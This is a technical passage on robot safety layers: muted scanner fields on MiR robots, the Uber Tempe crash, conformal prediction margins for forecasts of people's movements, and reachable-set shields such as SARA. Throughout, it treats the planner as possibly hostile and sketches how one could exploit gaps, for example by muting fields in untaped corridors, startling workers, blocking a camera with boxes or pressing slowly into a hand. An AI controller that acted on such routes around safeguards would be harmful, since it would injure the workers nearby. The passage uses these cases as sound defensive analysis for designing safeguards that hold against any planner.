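Muting begins when docking starts and continues until the robot has undocked and begun an action that requires it to plan a path. If the robot makes a short move relative to its current position straight after docking, the fields are still muted during that move.

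The scope of muting has changed too. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2020) describes the robot as shrinking its fields, a form of field switching, while the 2023 guide describes it as disabling them.

While the scanner fields are off, a different safety function limits the robot's speed. If either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 metres per second, the safety controller cuts the motor power and applies the brakes. MiR rates this function at performance level d, with a probability of dangerous failure of 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 400 years of continuous running. The planner can switch off the scanners, but not the speed limit that then applies.

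The limit makes a large difference to a collision. Compared with the top speed of 2.0 metres per second, it reduces the robot's kinetic energy by a factor of:

(2.0 / 0.3)² ≈ 44

If the vehicle weighs about 80 kilograms and carries its full 250-kilogram load, its energy falls from 660 joules to about 15.

Any delay between muting the scanner and enforcing the speed limit also matters. If the planner requests muting at full speed and the limit applies at once, the robot brakes immediately, just as it would if it had detected someone. If the safety controller allowed the robot a second to slow down, the robot could cover 2 metres with no scanner field and no effective speed limit. A designer who relies on the 0.3-metre limit should measure that delay.

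The speed limit does not account for whether a person can move away. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second would probably give someone in the open a hard push. If the person's back is to a wall, the robot's energy goes into their body. If 15 joules compress the body by 2 centimetres, the average force is about 740 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult.

The motors may then keep pushing. They can supply at least 100 newtons, the force needed to accelerate the loaded robot at its rated 0.3 metres per second squared. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, as in the company's braking tests, tyre grip would limit the push to about 1,900 newtons even if the drive wheels carried the whole weight. The actual force within this range depends on the motors. As with the pallet arm, a speed monitor would not react to this.

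Stopping the robot at the moment of contact does not solve the crushing problem either. In the company's tests, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second took 135 millimetres to stop when unloaded and 155 millimetres with a fully loaded shelf. Limiting crushing would require a cap on motor force, a bumper that cuts the power, or enough room for a person to get out of the way.

The manuals deal with this mainly by telling people to stay clear. The 2023 guide warns that a robot may hit people in its path during muting, and it requires the site to mark each area where this happens as a hazard zone and tell staff not to enter while the robot is working there. Mobile Industrial Robots' *General safety precautions*, written for a larger pallet-carrying robot, warns that the robot could hit and injure people standing next to it while its fields are muted. Clearpath Robotics' *Safety*, from a maker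 of outdoor vehicles, says that obstacle detection is off during docking and undocking and that people should keep the area clear.

Floor tape does not confine the robot, though, so an adversary could run a muting mission in a corridor without tape. Sites can draw forbidden zones on the robot's software map, but the company says these zones are not safety-rated and nobody should rely on them for protection.

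The 2020 guide also calls for escape routes at least 0.5 metres wide on both sides of the robot at all times, including in hazard zones. In the 1.2-metre space where a muted robot has just enough room to turn on the spot, two such routes would leave 0.2 metres for the robot. The space savings are therefore available only where people have another way out or cannot get in.

At a site where missions can mute the fields, the planner-independent worst case is therefore a heavy vehicle pressing somebody against a wall at low speed, anywhere it can drive. This is much better than a collision at 2.0 metres per second but considerably worse than a bruised foot, the worst case with the fields active.

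One type of marker, the L-marker, does not mute the fields. MiR gives it a docking accuracy of ±6 millimetres, compared with ±3 millimetres for the VL-marker in the 2025 MiR specifications. A site that has the space and can accept the lower accuracy can use L-markers to avoid automatic muting. If the administrator also leaves the mission action disabled, the planner has no software route left for requesting muting.

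Where docking does need muting, a hard-wired sensor could confirm that the robot has reached the dock before the safety controller accepts the planner's request. Like ABB's enabling signal, the request could then permit muting but not cause it. The dock would also need a barrier or a sensor to keep people out of the gap.

The company already uses physical signals elsewhere. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *Warning labels*, one of its robots has a steering handle, and the fields are muted while someone drives with it, which a planner cannot do. The MiR250 also has two hard-wired inputs that let equipment mounted on top slow it to 0.3 metres per second. If either wire breaks or otherwise loses its voltage, the robot slows down and the scanners stay on.

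### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, a Volvo, while an employee supervised from behind the wheel. Two decisions to avoid unwanted braking had removed protection that might have helped the pedestrian. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the timings.

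| Time before impact | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Uber's radar first detects the woman; the car is travelling at 71 km/h |
| 2.5 s | Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded, in a simulation |
| 1.4 s | Volvo's own emergency braking would have begun, in the same simulation |
| 1.2 s | Uber's software registers an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
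| 0.02 s | The employee takes the steering wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at about 63 km/h |

Uber's software detected the woman in plenty of time, but it classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

Uber added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software suppressed hard braking while it checked the hazard or the employee took over. It did not alert the employee when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact.

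The braking limits mattered as much as the delay. If the car had begun braking at 7 metres per second squared, the software's maximum, as soon as it registered the emergency, it would have reached the same spot at about 28 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the speed would still have been around 50 km/h. Removing the delay alone would probably not have been enough, unless the extra fraction of a second had let the woman get clear.

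The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking did not depend on Uber's classifications, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

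Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The system could cut the car's speed by at most about 45 km/h to protect a pedestrian, so it did not guarantee a limit on harm. The NTSB named the employee's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also found that disabling the Volvo systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of redundancy.

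In the terms used for the pallet cell, the planner taking control was the signal that suspended the safeguard. Emergency braking was available when a human drove but not when the experimental software did, although the software was the less proven driver. The only independent protection left was the employee, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own software was driving, so the conflict between the two systems could be resolved without switching one of them off.

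## Safeguards that anticipate how people will move

Half of the pallet cell's 1.6-metre protective field allows for someone who keeps walking straight at the arm until it stops. Few people do this, since most are walking to the storeroom and some are standing still. A safeguard that anticipated their movements could use a smaller field and stop the arm less often, but it would protect people only while they moved as expected. The limit on harm would cover a smaller set H of human movements, and a misbehaving planner might be able to cause people to move in ways outside that set.

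### Four assumptions about people

The assumptions that designers make about people range from modest to very demanding. The table starts with the most modest.

| Assumption | Who falls outside it | How a misbehaving planner could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approaches faster than a stated speed | Someone who hurries or runs | Startle people |
| A forecast of each person's path is right with a stated probability | Someone who does something unusual | Move in ways that people have not seen before |
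| People stay where they usually stand | A cleaner, a visitor or a technician | Give people a reason to go elsewhere, such as a dropped box |
| People act to avoid harm | Someone who has not noticed the arm or cannot get away | Wait until nobody is looking |

A limit on how fast people walk is a modest assumption because it allows them to go in any direction, turn round and change their minds, but it can still be wrong. ISO 13855 assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, while NIST cites fast walking speeds of 1.71 to 1.84. The standard's exclusion of running does not cover these speeds, since they are walking speeds.

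The pallet cell would need a 1.72-metre field to protect someone walking at 1.84 metres per second. If the field were 1.6 metres and the person's reach used up the allowance C, the arm would still be moving at about 0.3 metres per second when it touched them. Assuming a walking speed of 2.0 metres per second instead of 1.6 adds 0.2 metres to the field and covers fast walkers with some margin. The designer could also keep the 1.6-metre field and have a safety function limit the arm to about 1.77 metres per second.

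Some researchers assume lower human speeds than the standard does. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) illustrates how to tune a small arm that works near people's hands, and sets the maximum human speed at 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. A small workspace limits how far somebody can walk, but a hand needs very little room to move fast. The arm takes 0.23 seconds to react and stop, so the lower speed shortens the required separation by 0.18 metres compared with the standard's walking speed and by 0.28 metres compared with its 2.0 metres per second for reaching.

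Yang and colleagues advise comparing measurements from the cell's own sensors with validated ranges, including their uncertainty, rather than putting them into the separation formula as exact values. This advice is particularly sound for human speed, because a person measured at 0.5 metres per second can be walking at full speed a step later.

### What a forecast saves

Unlike a measurement, a forecast predicts where a person will be over the next second or so. If a learned model predicts that a worker will approach the pallet arm at no more than 0.5 metres per second, the field shrinks from 1.6 to 1.05 metres.

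If the worker walks at 1.6 metres per second after all, the field is 0.55 metres too short. The arm is still moving at 0.9 to 1.2 metres per second when it hits them, depending on how far they are reaching.

If 40 people cross the field per shift and the forecast is wrong for one person in a hundred, it fails about twice in every five shifts. At five crossings an hour, performance level d would allow only one wrong forecast in five million crossings.

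A misbehaving planner can do more harm than the model's average error suggests. If it can identify people whose movements the model tends to misjudge, such as those hurrying to answer a phone, it can extend the arm only when one of them passes.

The planner also affects how people move. Workers who have watched the arm repeat the same script for months walk past it casually. If a new planner swings the arm toward the aisle, some will speed up, step back or freeze. Engineers fitted the forecast to people walking past casually, so its error rate no longer applies. A safeguard that assumes only that people move no faster than walking speed still works, unless the arm frightens somebody into running.

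### How conformal prediction sets a margin

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for turning a forecast's past errors into a safety margin that holds with a stated probability. It works with any forecasting model, even a poor one, and needs no theory of how people walk. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the full proof, which is mostly a counting argument.

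Suppose engineers record 99 people crossing the pallet cell's field. For each person, they note the largest error, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual positions, then sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 0.4 metres, they use that as the margin around the next prediction. The next person has at least a 90% chance of staying within it.

This works because the next person's error is one of 100. If nothing sets that person apart from the other 99, the error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. For n recorded people and a permitted failure probability α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where:

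k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The formula also shows how much data a strict guarantee needs. If k is larger than n, the list has no kth error and the method gives no finite margin, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A guarantee of at most one failure in five million crossings therefore requires about five million recorded crossings. The pallet cell has 17,600 crossings a year, so collecting that many would take more than 280 years. Pooling data from a thousand similar cells would cut this to a few months, but only if people behave the same way in all of them.

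Published robot experiments usually aim for forecasts that hold in about 85 or 90% of cases. At 90%, the forecast could fail for four people per shift at the pallet cell. That reliability is enough for planning smooth movements around people, but far too low for a safety function.

The requirement that nothing sets the next person apart is called *exchangeability*. It means every ordering of the errors, old and new, is equally likely. Errors drawn independently from the same population meet this condition, but changing the planner generally violates it because people are then responding to a different robot.

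Even a well-behaved planner can break the condition by using the margin. A larger margin keeps the robot farther from people. They respond to the extra distance, which changes the errors that determined the margin. Engineers then need a new margin, which changes the robot's behaviour again.

### What happens when the planner changes

Simulations suggest that the effect can be large. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car driving near a pedestrian who moves away from it. The study deliberately used a forecast that ignored this reaction, and aimed to contain the pedestrian's whole path within the margin in 90% of runs. Margins based on a single round of data contained it in almost none. Recalculating the margin after each change of plan also failed in the early rounds, because each new margin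 was based on the pedestrian's response to the previous plan.

A margin calibrated once can turn out too small or too large when others react to the robot. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated small groups of vehicles that react to one another. With three vehicles, such a margin missed 40.4% of the actual positions, against a target of 10%. With two, it missed only 0.3%, against a target of 15%, and the controlled vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. A designer who doesn't know how people will react therefore cannot correct for their reactions by slightly widening the margin.

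A forecast can miss without causing a collision. Vehicles collided in only 2.3% of the three-vehicle runs, probably because they kept observing each other and replanning. But the promised probability applied to the forecast, not to collisions, and it was wrong by a factor of four.

Binny and Dixit's remedy is to collect new data under the new plan, recalculate the margin and repeat until the margin settles. In the three-vehicle case, this reduced the share of missed positions to 11.0%, slightly above the target. Also retraining the forecasting model in each round reduced it to 7.1%. Without retraining, the margins began to change again if the process continued. The margin is certain to settle only if each change in it causes a smaller change in the next round, and the method's guarantee applies only once the margin has settled.

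Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues wanted a guarantee that held after every update, so they added an allowance for the change of plan itself:

new margin = q + β × (largest change in the robot's commands)

Here q is the margin from the latest data, and β is the farthest a person's path can shift for each unit of change in the commands. Because the new plan also depends on the new margin, they derived a rule that takes both effects into account. When the latest data support a smaller margin than the current one, r, the rule gives:

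new margin = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

κ is β multiplied by how strongly the robot's plan responds to its margin. In a drone simulation, the margin started at 8 metres, the first data supported a margin of 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The first update therefore reduced the margin only to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.8 metres. By the fifth update, the margin was about 1 metre.

The method also kept to its 90% target in the car simulation. The drone experiment is weaker evidence, because the uncorrected methods caused no collisions there either. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and barely reacted to the changes. The proof that the margin settles requires κ below one third, so it did not cover this experiment, although the margin settled anyway.

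Applying the method to a real cell would require a value of β for real people. Nobody knows how far a worker might jump when an arm passes slightly closer than usual, and a small change in the arm's movement could cause a large and sudden reaction. The method could also require a lot of data. Each round in the car simulation used 1,000 runs, and the pallet cell, with 80 crossings in a 16-hour day, would need almost two weeks to collect that many after each change to the planner.

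Huang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating how people will respond to the robot's current plan, calculating a margin from the simulated errors and adjusting the plan before the robot moves. But their simulated people follow a standard collision-avoidance algorithm, so the guarantee depends on how closely real people move like the simulated ones.

Adaptive methods adjust the margin continually as errors come in. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the guarantee for one recent example covers only the long-run average of misses. A 10% average over a year would allow the forecast to fail for every person for five weeks.

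Changes outside the robot are easier to handle. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) lets the margin depend on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial data for the current conditions, and an extra allowance covers the model's errors. In the pallet cell, this method could deal with the rush at the end of a shift, but not with a planner that has started to pursue a wrong goal, because no sensor measures that.

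The same problem affects *safety filters*, software that adjusts a robot's commands to keep it within safe limits. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on errors in the robot's own model, gives a simple example. A system must keep its position at or above zero. Its model predicts that a positive command raises the position, but the command actually lowers it.

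Suppose engineers measure the model's error while the system runs on a constant negative command, which happens to be safe, and the filter uses that error as its margin. Near zero, the filter sends a positive command to move the system away from the boundary, but the command pushes it across. A larger margin makes it cross faster. Few real models are this wrong, but the example shows why an error measured under one controller may not predict what happens under another.

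None of these repairs improves the worst case that the designer can guarantee for every planner. If the planner can issue any command, its commands can change by the whole range between updates, and allowing for that makes the margin very large again. The method that guarantees every update needs a safe initial margin, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any permitted plan. That margin holds for every planner, but later reductions are valid only if something the planner cannot alter limits how much its commands change between updates.

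### A map of where people usually stand

Data about people can still make a cell more productive without weakening its safeguard. In November 2026, Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA, a manufacturing research institute in Stuttgart, reported a trial of this in two working robot cells at two companies. They mounted a depth camera in each cell and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software distinguished people working at the cell from passers-by and combined their positions into a map of how often someone occupied each part of the floor.

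The team then compared several protective fields. For each one, they used the separation formula to calculate the highest speed at which the arm could still stop in time, assuming people walk at 1.6 metres per second. They then replayed the recorded movements to count how many stops each field would have caused. The software recommended the field that lost the least time overall, counting both the stops and the slower movement.

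In one cell, the recommended field was 1.435 metres deep instead of 1.744. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues describe the figures as indicative, and confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing the full data. They studied only two cells and published no comparison over the same period, so some of the gain could have come from other changes.

The software has to weigh the time lost to slower motion against the time lost to stops. In the pallet cell, shrinking the field by the same 0.31 metres would require lowering the arm's top speed from 2.0 to 1.6 metres per second. If the arm spends a tenth of its time at top speed, this loses about 12 minutes per shift. With a manual reset after each stop, the smaller field saves time overall only if it prevents more than 16 of the 40 stops. With automatic restart, it never saves time overall, because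 all 40 stops together take little more than five minutes.

The map doesn't change the worst case, which is the same for any planner, because every field on the list already satisfies the separation formula. If the map is wrong, or a new planner changes where people walk, the cell stops more often than expected. An adversary that lures people into an unusual spot also causes more stops, but the arm still halts in time. As with graded slowing, a safety function has to enforce the lower speed.

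The camera is not connected to the arm's controls or its safety circuit, and the participating companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. A safety engineer reviews each proposal and puts any change through the usual acceptance procedure. Because the software used an estimated relation between speed and safety distance, the engineer has to check the proposed field against the arm's measured stopping distance.

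Using the same map to remove protection from places where people seldom go would be harder to justify. If nobody enters a corner of the pallet cell during ten recorded shifts, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, only visit rates above about 0.3 per shift. At 440 shifts a year, someone could still go there about 130 times a year. The most likely visitors are technicians and cleaners, who may not appear in the recordings.

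Bajrami and colleagues would like the field to adapt during operation, but note that the camera system would then have to be safety-rated. It would also have to keep choosing only among fields that are deep enough for the arm's enforced speed. The team found no further test customers even for the offline version, and the two companies were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing. The team therefore suggests choosing the field at the planning stage, before the first acceptance test.

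### Forecasts that help the planner avoid stops

A planner can also use a forecast to keep out of people's way while the safeguard ignores the forecast. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) applies this idea to a car overtaking another on a motorway. Its *shield* is a layer that checks each planned motion and replaces it with a safe one if the check fails.

The shield relies on a set of situations from which the robot can stay safe whatever the other driver does within the physical limits of their car. Before each action, it checks whether any possible response by the other driver would take the two cars outside this set. If so, the shield replaces the planned action with a fallback manoeuvre. The guarantee holds for any planner because the shield checks only the planned action, not how the planner chose it.

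A planner that ignores the shield keeps triggering it and drives badly, because fallback manoeuvres are often harsh. SHARP's planner estimates what the other driver intends and how likely each of their actions is to trigger the shield. It then chooses a route that avoids disruptive interventions. In simulations using human driving recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, this improved planning performance by at least 16% on average over a planner that did not anticipate the shield.

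The recorded drivers could not react to the simulated car, so the gain might differ on a real road. The safety guarantee does not depend on this. If the forecast is wrong, the shield intervenes more often.

The pallet cell could use a forecast in the same way. If the planner predicts that someone will walk past in ten seconds, it can place the next box on the far side of the pallet. The arm still stops if anyone enters the 1.6-metre field, so choosing the far side helps only if the stop doesn't apply there, for example because a safety-rated zone lets the arm keep working. Otherwise, the planner can at least finish a delicate movement before the stop.

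Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) use prediction for scheduling in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They train a network on recorded work to predict how much an existing safeguard will slow the robot, including the robot's average speed over the next 14 or 19 seconds. If the prediction is wrong, a job finishes later than planned, but the error doesn't bring anyone closer to a moving arm.

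### Relying on people to avoid harm

Some shields offer guarantees that rest on an assumption about how people will act. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue that a robot car cannot treat every other driver as an adversary, because it would have to keep a very large distance from everyone. They propose a weaker guarantee, called *safety modulo fault*, which covers only people who act to avoid a collision.

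The designer chooses a backup action for the robot, such as gentle braking, and a set of backup actions for the human, such as braking at some minimum rate while steering in any direction. Before the robot acts, the shield checks whether both could still come to a safe stop using these actions. If they could, the robot takes the planned action; otherwise, it takes its backup action.

A "fault" means only that the person did not behave as the model assumes. Inala and colleagues explicitly say that the shield, despite its name, does not work out who is to blame, and that the designer is responsible for choosing reasonable assumptions. In their simulations, the shield prevented accidents with both simulated drivers and real people using a keyboard, even when the planner ignored other cars altogether.

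Suppose a robot car needs four seconds to cross a junction, and another car is 50 metres away, approaching at 15 metres per second. If the other driver does not brake, that car arrives after 3.3 seconds, so a shield that assumes the worst makes the robot wait. If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the car travels only 44 metres in four seconds, so a shield that anticipates the braking can let the robot go first.

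The shield's guarantee applies to any planner, but it assumes that other drivers will brake when necessary. If a driver is looking at a phone, the cars may collide. The planner affects how often safety depends on the other driver braking. A cautious planner would usually leave a larger gap, while a misbehaving one could pull out in front of every car that has just enough room to brake. If one driver in a thousand is not paying attention, the misbehaving planner would likely cause a collision about once in every thousand such crossings.

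The argument for this weaker guarantee is strongest where people approach fast and the robot takes several seconds to stop. It is weak in the pallet cell, where allowing for a person who never slows down takes up 0.8 metres of floor. The arm stops half a second after the scanner detects someone. A worker who needs a full second to notice the arm and react would still be walking when it stopped, so assuming that workers will stop would not make the field smaller.

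## Designs that keep the worst case, and what they cost in throughput

Slowing, replanning and forecasting do not change the worst case as long as nobody's safety depends on them. Designs that meet this condition have an outer layer that slows the arm near people, picks another route or predicts where someone will walk, and an inner, safety-rated layer that stops the arm. The designer sizes the inner layer as if the outer one did not exist.

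Suppose the pallet cell's inner layer measures distance from the arm, so the arm can avoid a stop by working on the far side of the pallet while somebody walks past. If the outer layer avoids 30 of the 40 stops in a shift and each stop takes 8 seconds, it saves four minutes. A planner that ignores people loses the four minutes, but the arm still stops in time. A hostile planner could waste the whole shift, because the inner layer limits harm but not lost output.

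A designer can check a two-layer cell by recalculating the separation distance without the outer layer. If the distance changes, the inner layer depends on the outer one. A 0.6-metre field that depends on a slow-down request fails this check.

### A replanner above a safety module

Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, measured how much time a good outer layer can save. Their safety module continuously applies the separation formula, limiting the arm to the highest speed from which it can still stop in time. A replanner above it searches for a quicker route up to five times a second. It estimates the factor by which the module would slow the arm on each stretch of a route, then multiplies the stretch's normal travel time by that factor.

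In the pallet cell, an arm heading toward a person 1 metre away may move at about 1.2 metres per second instead of 2.0, so that stretch takes about two thirds longer. A detour that stays clear of the person is quicker if it adds less than that to the full-speed travel time.

In the tests, an arm shared a table with an operator who stayed for 5, 10 or 20 seconds. In simulation, the replanner cut movement time by about 60% in the 20-second case, compared with an arm that only slowed down and waited. The reduction depends on how long the operator stays, because the waiting arm loses more time on longer visits. It was smaller with a real arm capped at 30% of its top speed, because the operator often left before the arm reached the rerouted part of its path.

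The tests also included a replanner that looked only for the shortest route. It kept bringing the arm close to the operator, so the safety module kept the arm almost at a standstill. In a two-layer design, a planner that ignores people should lose time, as this one did.

These results measure throughput, not how well the system protects the operator. An ordinary depth camera located the operator, and the safety module was software that scaled the commanded speed. In a factory, a safety function would have to check that the arm had actually slowed, because the module only commands a lower speed.

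### Keeping a verified stop ready

A fixed field stops the arm even when the arm is far from the person or moving away. A shield can avoid many of these stops by repeatedly checking the arm's actual movement. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents a shield for an arm whose planner learns by trial and error. The planner sends new target joint angles five times a second, and the shield checks every 4 milliseconds that the arm can still stop before anyone reaches it.

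Each check has four steps:

1. The shield takes the next short piece of the planner's intended path and adds a fail-safe path, which brakes the arm to a standstill along the same route.
2. It calculates the *reachable set* of the arm, meaning all the space the arm could occupy during the short piece and the braking.
3. It calculates the reachable set of every part of a person's body over the same period, assuming only a top speed and a measurement error.
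4. If the two sets do not overlap, the arm carries out the short piece and the shield keeps the new fail-safe path in reserve. If they overlap, the arm brakes along the fail-safe path from the previous check.

The safety proof shows by induction that the arm always has a verified way to stop, whatever the planner proposes. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose it later has a verified fail-safe path in reserve. If the next check passes, the arm moves on with a new verified path, and if the check fails, it follows the old one and comes to rest. The old path is still valid because the earlier check covered everywhere the person could have gone in the meantime.

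The shield reduces lost throughput by measuring the required separation from where the arm is and where it is going. An arm on the far side of the pallet can keep working, and a braking arm can speed up again as soon as a check passes. The shield does not shorten braking itself. If sensing and calculation take the same 0.1 seconds as the pallet cell's scanner, and the measurement allowance is also the same, an arm moving at 2.0 metres per second toward an approaching person still needs 1.6 metres.

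Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with a recorded human figure that walked up to the robot's table and worked there with a wrench. When the arm's goals were random, the unshielded arm had dangerous collisions in about 20% of runs. In a second task, where the person stood in the most direct path, the unshielded arm hit the person in almost every run during the first half of training and in about 25% of runs later. The shielded arm had no dangerous collisions in either task.

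The early part of training is a reasonable test of whether the shield depends on the planner, because the planner chose its first 5,000 actions at random, but a hostile planner would be a harder test. The human movements were also limited, since they all came from one recording with small changes to its position and starting time.

The trained arm reached about 65% of the random goals with or without the shield. With the shield, another 25% of runs timed out, usually with the person blocking the way, and in 10% the recorded person walked into the stationary arm. In the second task, only the shielded planner learned to go around the person. Collisions kept ending the unshielded planner's attempts.

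### When contact is allowed

The newer SARA shield, described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, uses the same induction but does not always stop the arm before contact. If the reachable sets of the arm and person overlap, the shield determines whether the person could be trapped and calculates the energy the arm would have at contact. The check passes if that energy is below the limit for the body part, the tool's shape and the type of contact.

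A body part can be trapped between the arm and a fixed object, or between two parts of the arm. The shield rules out trapping against a table, for example, if any one of these conditions holds:

- The body part cannot reach the table during the checked period.
- The gap between arm and table stays wider than the body part.
- Every relevant point on that part of the arm is moving away from the table.

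For the second condition, the shield uses body measurements that 95% of people do not exceed, and somebody has to tell the system if a larger person is working nearby. It also treats body parts that could touch each other as a single part, because a gap too wide to trap one hand may trap two.

Separating the two types of contact matters most for sharp tools. The table gives some of the shield's energy limits as speeds for an arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, as in the paper's pendulum tests.

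| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand free to move, sharp edge | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Trapped hand, sharp edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Chest free to move, sharp edge | 0.2 J | 0.30 m/s |
| Hand, blunt surface, free or trapped | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Face, blunt surface, free or trapped | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |

The limit for a wedge-shaped tool hitting a free hand looks wrong. It is 2.0 joules, four times the limit for a blunt surface. The blunt limit comes from the robot standard, whereas the wedge limit comes from tests of skin damage on a substitute for human skin. For the face, the shield caps a sharp tool's energy at the blunt limit, and it would be sensible to do the same for the hand and forearm.

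The pallet robot would gain little from permitted contact, because it is so heavy that it would have to slow almost to a stop anyway. The method suits small arms with light tools.

### What the SARA shield assumes

The proof holds for any planner, but it depends on more premises than the proof for a full stop on a fixed field. First, the system must know where each body part is, within a known error and delay. The experiments used motion tracking for this, but laser scanners or depth cameras could also supply the positions. A planner could break this premise by building a wall of boxes in front of a camera, just as it could create a blind spot for a scanner.

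The shield also assumes that no body part approaches the arm faster than 1.6 metres per second. Its predecessor used 2.0, the ISO 13855 figure for distances under half a metre. A shield meant for work at such close range should therefore use 2.0, which would make the arm slow down earlier.

Another premise is that people do not move into harmful contact, so the closing speed never exceeds the robot's own speed. If a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms moves at 1.6 metres per second toward a sharp edge approaching at the permitted 0.42, the collision involves about 1.1 joules, nearly three times the limit. Even a stationary edge, which any workshop has, would give 0.67 joules. But a hostile planner could place the edge in the path of a moving hand, so relying on this premise also requires a blunt or covered tool.

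The motion controller has to follow the intended and fail-safe paths within a known error. The shield also needs values for each joint's maximum speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The energy calculation depends on the moving mass, so the shield needs the mass of whatever the gripper is holding or has to assume the heaviest load.

The surroundings are harder to map in a pallet cell. The shield needs a fixed map of every object that could trap somebody, but the stack of boxes grows with each cycle and its shape depends on the planner. The designer could map the whole space above the pallet as solid. The shield would then treat any contact there as trapping, which keeps the limit but slows the arm where it does most of its work.

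Finally, the shield limits the first impact but not any squeezing that follows. In the experiments, a force sensor at the end of the arm triggered a separate reaction within 100 milliseconds. Without a safety-rated version of that reaction, a planner could move the arm slowly into a person's hand and keep pushing.

### How much movement the shield preserves

The throughput comparison used recordings of six people, who each did five tasks for three minutes at a robot's table. They stacked blocks, built towers, solved a puzzle, turned screws and assembled parts while the real arm stood still. The researchers then simulated the arm moving back and forth among the recorded people under different safeguards, and measured how much of its planned movement it completed compared with an arm without a safeguard. The last column shows whether the paper considers each method proved safe under its assumptions.

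| Safeguard, with a blunt tool | Movement completed | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Stay at or below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop just in time to prevent contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limit energy, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% | No |
| SARA, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
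| SARA | 92.6% | Yes |

The fixed zone did badly because people were working inside it almost all the time. Tracking them raised the figure from 6.8% to 59.2% without permitting any contact with a moving arm. This was about three fifths of the total improvement, and tracking also works for a large arm. The rest came from permitting gentle contact, including about 10 percentage points from separating free contact from trapping.

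The results were similar on a real arm with people working around it. The arm completed 93.7% of its movement with the SARA shield and 55.9% when it had to stop before contact.

The researchers also tested contact by driving the arm into a force-measuring device five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 readings exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand, so the tests confirm how the arm behaves once the shield expects contact, but not whether the sensors would detect a person.

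In a second experiment, the arm hit a pendulum 145 times at energy settings from 0.1 to 0.7 joules. The pendulum never gained more energy than the setting allowed. This is weaker evidence, because the pendulum receives all of the arm's energy only if the collision is perfectly elastic and the two masses match. If the arm and a pendulum of equal mass moved off together after the collision, the pendulum would receive only a quarter of the energy. The faster collisions transferred less energy than expected, which suggests that some of it went elsewhere.

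None of these experiments used a planner that tried to cause harm. The support for that case comes from the proof and any evidence that its assumptions hold in a particular robot cell. The shield's software and sensors would also need to be as reliable as the safety functions they replace.

### Stop zones that follow the arm

Neuromeka's soldering cell went into production with a monitor that relied partly on slowing the arms. Kim and colleagues also built an alternative that stops the arms if a person or object enters a sphere around any part of them. Each sphere grows as the part inside it speeds up. This alternative added 11% to production time compared with no intervention, while the production monitor added 9%. On a motor that takes 159 seconds, the difference is about 3 seconds.

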